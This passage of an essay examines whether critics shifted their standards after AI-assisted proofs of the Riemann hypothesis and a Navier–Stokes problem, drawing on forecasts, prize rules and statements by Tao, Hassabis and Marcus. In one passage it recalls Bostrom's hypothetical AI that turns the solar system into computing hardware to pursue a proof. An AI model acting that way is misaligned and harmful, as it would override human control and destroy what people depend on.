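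A commenter on Calegari's post asked whether Conrad would also reject the classification of finite simple groups, since nobody understands all of that proof. The two cases are only partly comparable, because different specialists wrote and understood different parts of the classification, whereas on 20 November there were large parts of the Riemann proof that nobody understood.

The critics have a stronger case about explanation. Thomas Tymoczko and William Thurston had raised similar concerns about the four-colour theorem, but people had designed that proof and left routine cases to a computer. In the Riemann proof, people could not yet explain the central estimate. Anyone who defends it by comparing it to the four-colour theorem therefore has to accept that it leaves much more unexplained.

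That doesn't mean Alpöge should have withheld the proof until he understood it. Sernau, Rubinstein, Adriazola and Holtz could start explaining the argument only because the code was public, and within two weeks they had made considerable progress. The association's claim that the announcement fails to advance understanding was true of the original 17 million lines alone, but it will no longer be true of the result if specialists can turn the shorter versions into a theory that people use. Meanwhile, mathematicians are treating the theorem as a reason to study the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

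The association's concern about corporate power remains even if everyone comes to understand the proof. Anthropic's staff found the proof and produced its main simplification, with more access to models and computers than most mathematicians have.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's response

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and wrote that a proof "had been found and formally verified". This wording was more definite than the statement's reference to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. The institute named Alpöge but did not mention Claude or Anthropic.

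The institute did not say that the problem was solved for the purposes of the prize. It expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and looked forward to the insights that the struggle would bring. It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but said that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" remain valid. It also defended the unhurried pace of the process.

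The word "required" overstates the rules, which call for general acceptance but not understanding. When the institute wrote them, it had little reason to require both, because mathematicians could accept a long proof only after some of them had read and understood it. With Lean, they can now accept a proof before anyone understands it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof after one day, when nobody understood it. If the rest of the world's mathematicians do the same, the proof will meet the condition as written. If the institute then insists on an explanation, it will be adding a requirement.

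Even so, the institute had asked for understanding before it responded to Alpöge, first in its description of the Navier–Stokes problem and again in September after OpenAI's proof. The rules also indirectly require something close to an explanation, because journal referees need an argument they can follow. But a journal could publish a short article that relies on the Lean code for the rest of the proof, much as the *Annals of Mathematics* once relaxed its standards for the computer part of the Kepler proof. The institute would then have to say whether it considers understanding a separate condition.

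The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't have to decide yet. Alpöge has released only code, on his own website, so the two-year wait has not started. He says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

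## Which criteria changed after each milestone

The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) may yet ask for more than its rules require before it pays for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts say that the requirements increase after every success. To check this, we need to know who asked for what, and when. Some of that information is in prize rules and benchmarks, and more is in surveys, betting markets and interviews from before the proofs of 2026, in which many people predicted when AI would solve the Millennium Prize problems or said what it would mean if AI solved one.

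### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. Each task received about 250 estimates. One task was to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. Each respondent gave three dates with a probability for each. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

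On average, the survey's respondents gave this task a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within 27 years, by about 2050. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. No other task on the list had a later date. The respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals five years earlier, and to wire a new house ten years earlier. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years after the survey.

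The respondents also seem to have misjudged what such a proof would take. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, they expected this to happen slightly before AI could solve a Millennium problem. The three-year gap means little, because the format of a question alone could double the answer. The 50% point for this general milestone was 34 years away when the survey asked for the probability by given years, but 17 years away when it asked for the year that matched a given probability. Even so, they clearly did not expect a Millennium problem to be solved long before AI matched people in general. Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar mistake about chess.

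Forecasters who followed the question more closely were also too cautious. In November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability at 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Forecasts on other Metaculus questions were September 2031 for the next solution by anyone and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. On another forecasting site, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had an average answer of March 2034.

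Expectations stayed low even after the Navier–Stokes proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was warier of such guesses than most. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more, and the next morning he woke to the news that AI had apparently proved the hypothesis.

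One event can't refute a 10% forecast, and these forecasts all concern nearly the same event, so their shared error is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts still make it harder to revise past expectations in hindsight. Someone who expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2059 can't easily say in 2026 that it had always been easy for machines.

Mowshowitz quotes a report that one prediction market's price for P versus NP being settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. He thought the old price was too low but called the jump an overreaction. These traders took the proof as a sign that AI would soon solve another Millennium Prize problem, which is the opposite of explaining it away.

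### What would count as an AI solution

Prediction markets also need a definition of success before they can pay out, and their definitions differed. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. It requires a peer-reviewed paper or the CMI's acceptance. People may prompt the model but may not add new mathematical insight. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* does not require the CMI's recognition. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* rules out any human assistance while the system works on the problem. A market listed on Struct, which closed at the end of 2025, relied mainly on the CMI's announcements.

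OpenAI's 2026 Navier–Stokes proof might satisfy the 2030 market's rule on human insight, but no journal had published it by early December. It would probably fail the 2035 market's stricter rule, because OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents. The Riemann proof, also from 2026, may fail both rules, because Levent Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting. The 2032 market does not require waiting for a journal or the CMI.

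A trader who held two of these contracts could win one bet and lose the other on the same proof, even if no one had changed the rules. People already disagreed in 2025 about how much human help an "AI solution" allows and who has to confirm it.

### Sutherland's remark

Eliezer Yudkowsky says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did so at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, according to Howlett (2026) in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*. During a coffee break, a group of participants agreed that they didn't care whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. When Howlett asked whether this applied to the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs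 would then be "the least of our problems".

Howlett published the remark in May 2026, six months before the proof. In the same article, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of progress on the hypothesis that "nothing is happening" and that he did not expect that to change.

A remark over coffee is a loose test, but this one has a known speaker and date. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Williams also mentions, gives Yudkowsky less support. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The danger comes from how the AI pursues its goal, and it would be just as great if the AI never found a proof.

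Sutherland helped check the proof in November. He could still think mathematicians have little to fear from Claude without contradicting himself, because he had spoken of an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and Claude proved it with a strong mathematician's help.

Elsewhere in the 2024 conversation, the participants said they wanted to read the proof. In November 2026 they got 17 million lines of code. Any of them who were disappointed were applying a standard they had stated two years earlier.

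### Hassabis on asking the question

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set a different standard. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that current systems can solve hard problems but lack true creativity. He wants to see one come up with a conjecture as beautiful or meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, and he considers this "much more difficult" than solving hard problems. At Davos in January 2026, he told Kantrowitz that no number of solved Erdős problems would amount to true invention (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*).

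He also proposed more specific tests. One is to train a model only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another is to have an AI invent a game as elegant as Go. He would want several such successes before he considered a system even a candidate for human-level general intelligence.

Hassabis ranked asking above solving when he already expected AI to solve a Millennium problem soon. According to the description of Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, in January 2025 he expected his company to have a solution within a year to a year and a half. Another company found one after about twenty months. Because he had expected such a result, the proofs of 2026 give him no reason to revise his ranking.

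The Riemann hypothesis is an awkward example for Hassabis, though. In the passage Aaronson quotes from the 1859 paper, Riemann calls his conjecture very probable, mentions "some fleeting vain attempts" at a proof, and puts it aside because he does not need it. It took others 167 years to prove what he had stated in a few lines. Hassabis could answer that Riemann first had to develop the theory that made the question worth asking, and that very few conjectures guide a subject for so long.

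That answer is reasonable, but it makes the test hard to apply. Nobody in 1860 could have known how much the conjecture would matter. Mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a question was a good one, even though Lean can check a proof in a day. Hassabis asks only that mathematicians agree a conjecture is meaningful, and people who don't want to credit a machine will find it easier to withhold that agreement than to deny that it won a chess game.

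### The cases compared

The table compares these standards with those from the earlier cases. The last column matters most for the charge, because the goalposts have not moved if different people asked for different things.

| Criterion stated in advance | Who and when | Met? | What people asked for next | Did the same people ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that beats everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Hofstadter, 1979 | A program won in 1997 without it | Music and literature | Yes, but music was already on his list |
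| Referees check the whole proof | Leading journals, by custom | No, for the Kepler conjecture | Less checking of the computer part | Yes, the *Annals of Mathematics* |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | Yes, in 2025 | Research problems | No, and Christiano conceded the bet |
| Solving Olympiad problem 3 or 6 would be a leap forward | A writer for Epoch AI, 2025 | Yes, problem 3 | More than this problem had required | Yes |
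| A listed open problem is worth solving | Epoch AI, 2026 | An AI system offered a solution | A problem whose solution is publishable | Yes |
| AI solves an open Erdős problem autonomously | Barreto, 2025 | Yes, more or less, in January 2026 | More important problems | Mostly others |
| AI makes a major advance autonomously | Google DeepMind, early 2026 | Yes, on Gowers's judgment, in May | A proof that needs many hints | No, Gowers asked |
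| Somebody settles the Jacobian conjecture | Smale, 1998, as a problem for mathematicians | Yes, in more than two variables | An explanation of the counterexample | No |
| AI writes a delicate 150-page proof | Buzzard, July 2026 | Yes, 166 pages in September | A reason why the Riemann hypothesis is true | Yes, about a different proof |
| A proof of any one of four Navier–Stokes statements | CMI's official description | Yes, two of them | A proof without an outside force | No, and Fefferman was satisfied |
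| Publication, two years' wait and general acceptance | CMI, 2018 | Not yet, for either proof | Human understanding | Yes |
| AI poses a conjecture as good as Riemann's | Hassabis, early 2026 | No | | |

OpenAI's October release has no row, because nobody seems to have said beforehand how many solved problems would count as a success.

Most of the later demands were existing conditions that were now being enforced. The CMI had its two-year wait long before Alpöge's proof. Well before OpenAI proved that a fluid can break down with an outside force, specialists had wanted to know whether it can do so without one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the money until people understand the proof. This makes an ordinary delay sound like a refusal, because the two-year wait would have prevented anyone from receiving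 the prize in December 2026, even for a proof that every mathematician understood.

In three cases, people replaced a test that turned out to measure less than its author had thought: Hofstadter's chess criterion, problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad, and the open problem that Epoch AI removed from its list. The first two changes are easy to defend because the evidence against the test was about the task itself. Epoch's change is more doubtful because it came after an AI-generated solution.

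No case in the table clearly shows someone dropping a criterion only because a machine had met it. The CMI could become the first clear case if the Riemann proof meets the institute's published conditions and the institute still insists on an explanation.

Kevin Buzzard did not move the goalposts, although his row looks like the most obvious case of it. Events overtook him very quickly. His July remark described what AI could do at the time, and his November remark accurately reported the state of knowledge about one theorem. He had not said that a long proof would settle anything.

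### Experiments on the AI effect

Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants to test how people in general react to AI successes, which records of what experts said can't show. They first sorted human traits into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think are distinctively human, such as humour, beliefs and personality.

The researchers then ran four experiments in which some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about an unrelated topic or read nothing. In one experiment, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 participants read about either AI or trees, then rated 20 traits by how essential they were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human traits. In another experiment, the researchers simply told people that AI was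 improving and found the same effect.

Contrary to the researchers' other prediction, participants did not downgrade the traits that humans share with AI. People who had just read about clever machines still thought logic was as essential to being human as everyone else did. They did give more weight to what machines seemed to lack. This supports only half of the usual story about the AI effect, in which people stop valuing an ability once a machine has it.

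The studies also measured something slightly different from the charge against sceptics. They measured what people think makes somebody human, and a trait can be essential to that without being a sign of intelligence. They compared groups of people at one time, so they did not show anyone abandoning a test they had set earlier. Santoro and Monin add that their participants read the articles before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether regular users would still react this way.

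Other experiments found the opposite reaction. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who encountered humanlike machines then judged real people as less human, as if the two categories had moved closer together. When the machines had abilities that no person has, this effect weakened and people contrasted humans with machines instead. How people respond therefore seems to depend on whether they see the machine as similar to themselves. Neither set of experiments provides much evidence about number theorists, who have professional reasons for wanting more than Lean's confirmation that a proof is correct.

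### Is the charge fair?

The best evidence for the charge is that the demand that got the most attention nearly always came just after a success and was nearly always harder to meet than the one before. After chess, people pointed to creative work. After the Olympiad, they pointed to research, and after the two disproofs of 2026, to proofs that need a new idea. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, they asked for an explanation.

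But the same sequence can appear without anybody changing their mind. Suppose ten critics each hold a different standard and never revise it. Each time a machine meets a critic's standard, that critic concedes or loses interest, as Paul Christiano did after the Olympiad. Journalists then quote the critics who are still unsatisfied, whose standards are higher because the lower ones have been met. Someone who follows only the headlines will see a single sceptic who keeps asking for more. The 2025 market terms and the remarks of Hassabis and the Harvard group show that many different standards did coexist before the proofs.

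People also lowered some standards, which would be hard to explain if sceptics always tightened the rules after a success. The *Annals* accepted less checking for the computer part of the Kepler proof. Epoch AI became more willing to count joint human and AI solutions as AI results, and Christiano conceded even though the winning models had not used Lean.

The defence works less well for critics who never said what would satisfy them, because they stated no criterion that could be checked for changes. Gary Marcus comes close to this. In 2025 he discounted the Olympiad gold medals as remote from original mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the new result "truly, genuinely amazing" but discounts it too, on the grounds that Alpöge guided the work, the proof depended on Lean and its library Mathlib, and nothing shows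 that the method will work in medicine or business.

Marcus had not promised that original mathematics would satisfy him, so he broke no commitment. He can also point to a 2024 prediction that methods relying on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. Some of his details are wrong. He repeats the mistaken length of 250,000 pages, and he says the collaboration took months, while Alpöge's timeline for this proof covers about six weeks. But his main objection, that success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, does not depend on them.

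He compares the proof with Deep Blue's victory, an amazing feat by a special-purpose machine that led to little else. Chess does show that a machine can master a task without the wider ability people thought the task required, which is the best general reason not to treat any famous problem as a final test. But the comparison is weaker as a description of the Riemann proof, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Lean and Mathlib are special-purpose tools, but Claude is a general model that people use for many other things, and the same family of models disproved the Jacobian conjecture in a different branch of mathematics.

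Yudkowsky draws a far more alarming conclusion from a similar observation. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky both think AI does best where somebody can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world is like that. Williams allows that AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If AI proved another famous theorem, that would not show which of them is right, because a computer can check that result too. Judging AI's ability outside mathematics requires evidence from tasks outside it.

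Tao gave a narrower reason for valuing the Riemann hypothesis in a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes. He said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between previously separate areas. Alpöge's account appears to describe such a connection, since it uses automorphic forms to carry Stepanov's method over to whole numbers. But two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts. Specialists can settle whether the proof contains new ideas by reading the shorter versions, and their answer will be better evidence about the AI system's originality than the fame of the problem.

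### When "solved" gets looser

Like sceptics, people who announce a success can change the standard, in their case lowering it by stretching the word "solved". In October 2025, Kevin Weil described old solutions that GPT-5 had found in the literature as solutions to unsolved problems. People who offered false proofs that P equals NP used a formal statement that meant something else. In October 2026, OpenAI counted hundreds of solved problems in papers that it later called raw data.

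People can also use the word "AI" too loosely. Marcus notes that many social media users credited the Riemann proof to AI alone. Alpöge himself had said from the start that he and Claude found it together.

It is also possible to claim afterwards that everyone had agreed on a test. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he says that the warnings about the Riemann hypothesis go back three decades. Sutherland's remark and the survey by Grace and colleagues show that people did regard such a proof as a very distant milestone. But the survey spoke of Millennium problems in general and did not ask about danger, so this evidence falls well short of a thirty-year agreement about one theorem. Aaronson's title makes a joke of a similar kind. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name from 2021 for language models, and it suggests that they only recombine text. The Riemann proof makes that view much harder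 to hold, but the phrase itself never said what a parrot could not prove. (Aaronson had to add a note for readers who thought he was using the insult seriously.)

Some demands that look like moving the goalposts were responses to loose claims. After several "new" solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be old, users of Thomas Bloom's site asked one another to search the literature before announcing anything. After people found that some Lean projects had proved the wrong statement, experts insisted on checking the statement separately. These rules are stricter than the earlier ones, but an honest solution meets them easily.

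### Tao's case for digesting proofs

Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* gives the most developed argument for requiring more of a proof. He based it on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 and dated it 18 August, three weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof and three months before the Riemann proof.

Tao tries to write down what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. This would reward wrong proofs, so he adds that somebody must verify each proof. A verified proof might still be one that nobody understands, so he adds that the author must explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept it, and finally work it into the standard theory of the field, replacing the first proof with the right one. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

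Tao argues that mathematicians could once talk as if only the first goal mattered because the others usually came with it. Someone who solved a hard problem tended to invent a technique along the way, which others then learned, taught and put in textbooks. AI can solve the problem without achieving the other goals. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he called the Millennium problems "lighthouses" because they attract human effort. On that view, a solution that teaches people nothing would stop the problem from attracting that effort and give them little in return.

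The list's history suggests that its criteria predate language models, rather than being new demands that sceptics add each time machines meet the last one. Mathematicians were receiving false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email long before language models could write one, and Tao quotes William Thurston's 1994 essay in support of the list. Tao also says explicitly that his own essay is not about what AI can do. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and then considers what mathematicians should value.

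He applies the answer to people too. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it with proper attribution. He wants mathematicians to care less about who was first and more about explaining, refereeing and organizing what they know. These are proposals for reforming mathematics, and it is a misreading to cite them as evidence that Claude is less capable than it seems.

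In one sentence, Tao does judge results. He regards a proof that no person can properly explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. By that rule, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it, and he should have waited. But "incomplete" is a confusing word for the proof, which had no missing steps in November but was not yet fully useful to other mathematicians.

The later goals on the list would also make poor tests of a machine. Tao says that authors and their tools can't secure acceptance by themselves, and that he doesn't believe people can be replaced as referees. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations from June 2026 that he endorses, says that credit should go to people, not automated systems. These conditions make sense as statements of what mathematicians want from one another, but no AI system could meet them alone, however capable it became.

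Clear explanation is different because AI might become good at it. Tao thinks its record is mixed. It writes fluently but dwells on trivial points and hurries past the new ones, and very smooth text can hide the places where a reader should slow down. But McBurnett points out that people used AI for most of the shortening and explaining of the Riemann proof in the ten days after its release. If AI gets much better at this, digesting proofs will still matter, but it will be a less secure occupation for mathematicians than some now hope.

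Others want to change the rewards more openly. McBurnett describes an essay in which Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compare theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it stops working as money. They therefore want recognition to go to teaching, explanation and judgment, which have brought little recognition so far. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and says he already held these views.) Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, also calls for a new way to reward expertise. These writers say that they are changing a criterion because machines have met it.

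Mathematicians who stop valuing priority just as machines start to prove theorems first have an obvious interest in the change. Thurston's essay shows that the values replacing priority are old, but for thirty years afterwards the profession still gave its highest honours mainly for new theorems. The suspicion of self-interest would be easier to dismiss if hiring committees and prize juries also applied Tao's standard to human work, and gave as much credit for finding the right proof of an old theorem as for proving it first.
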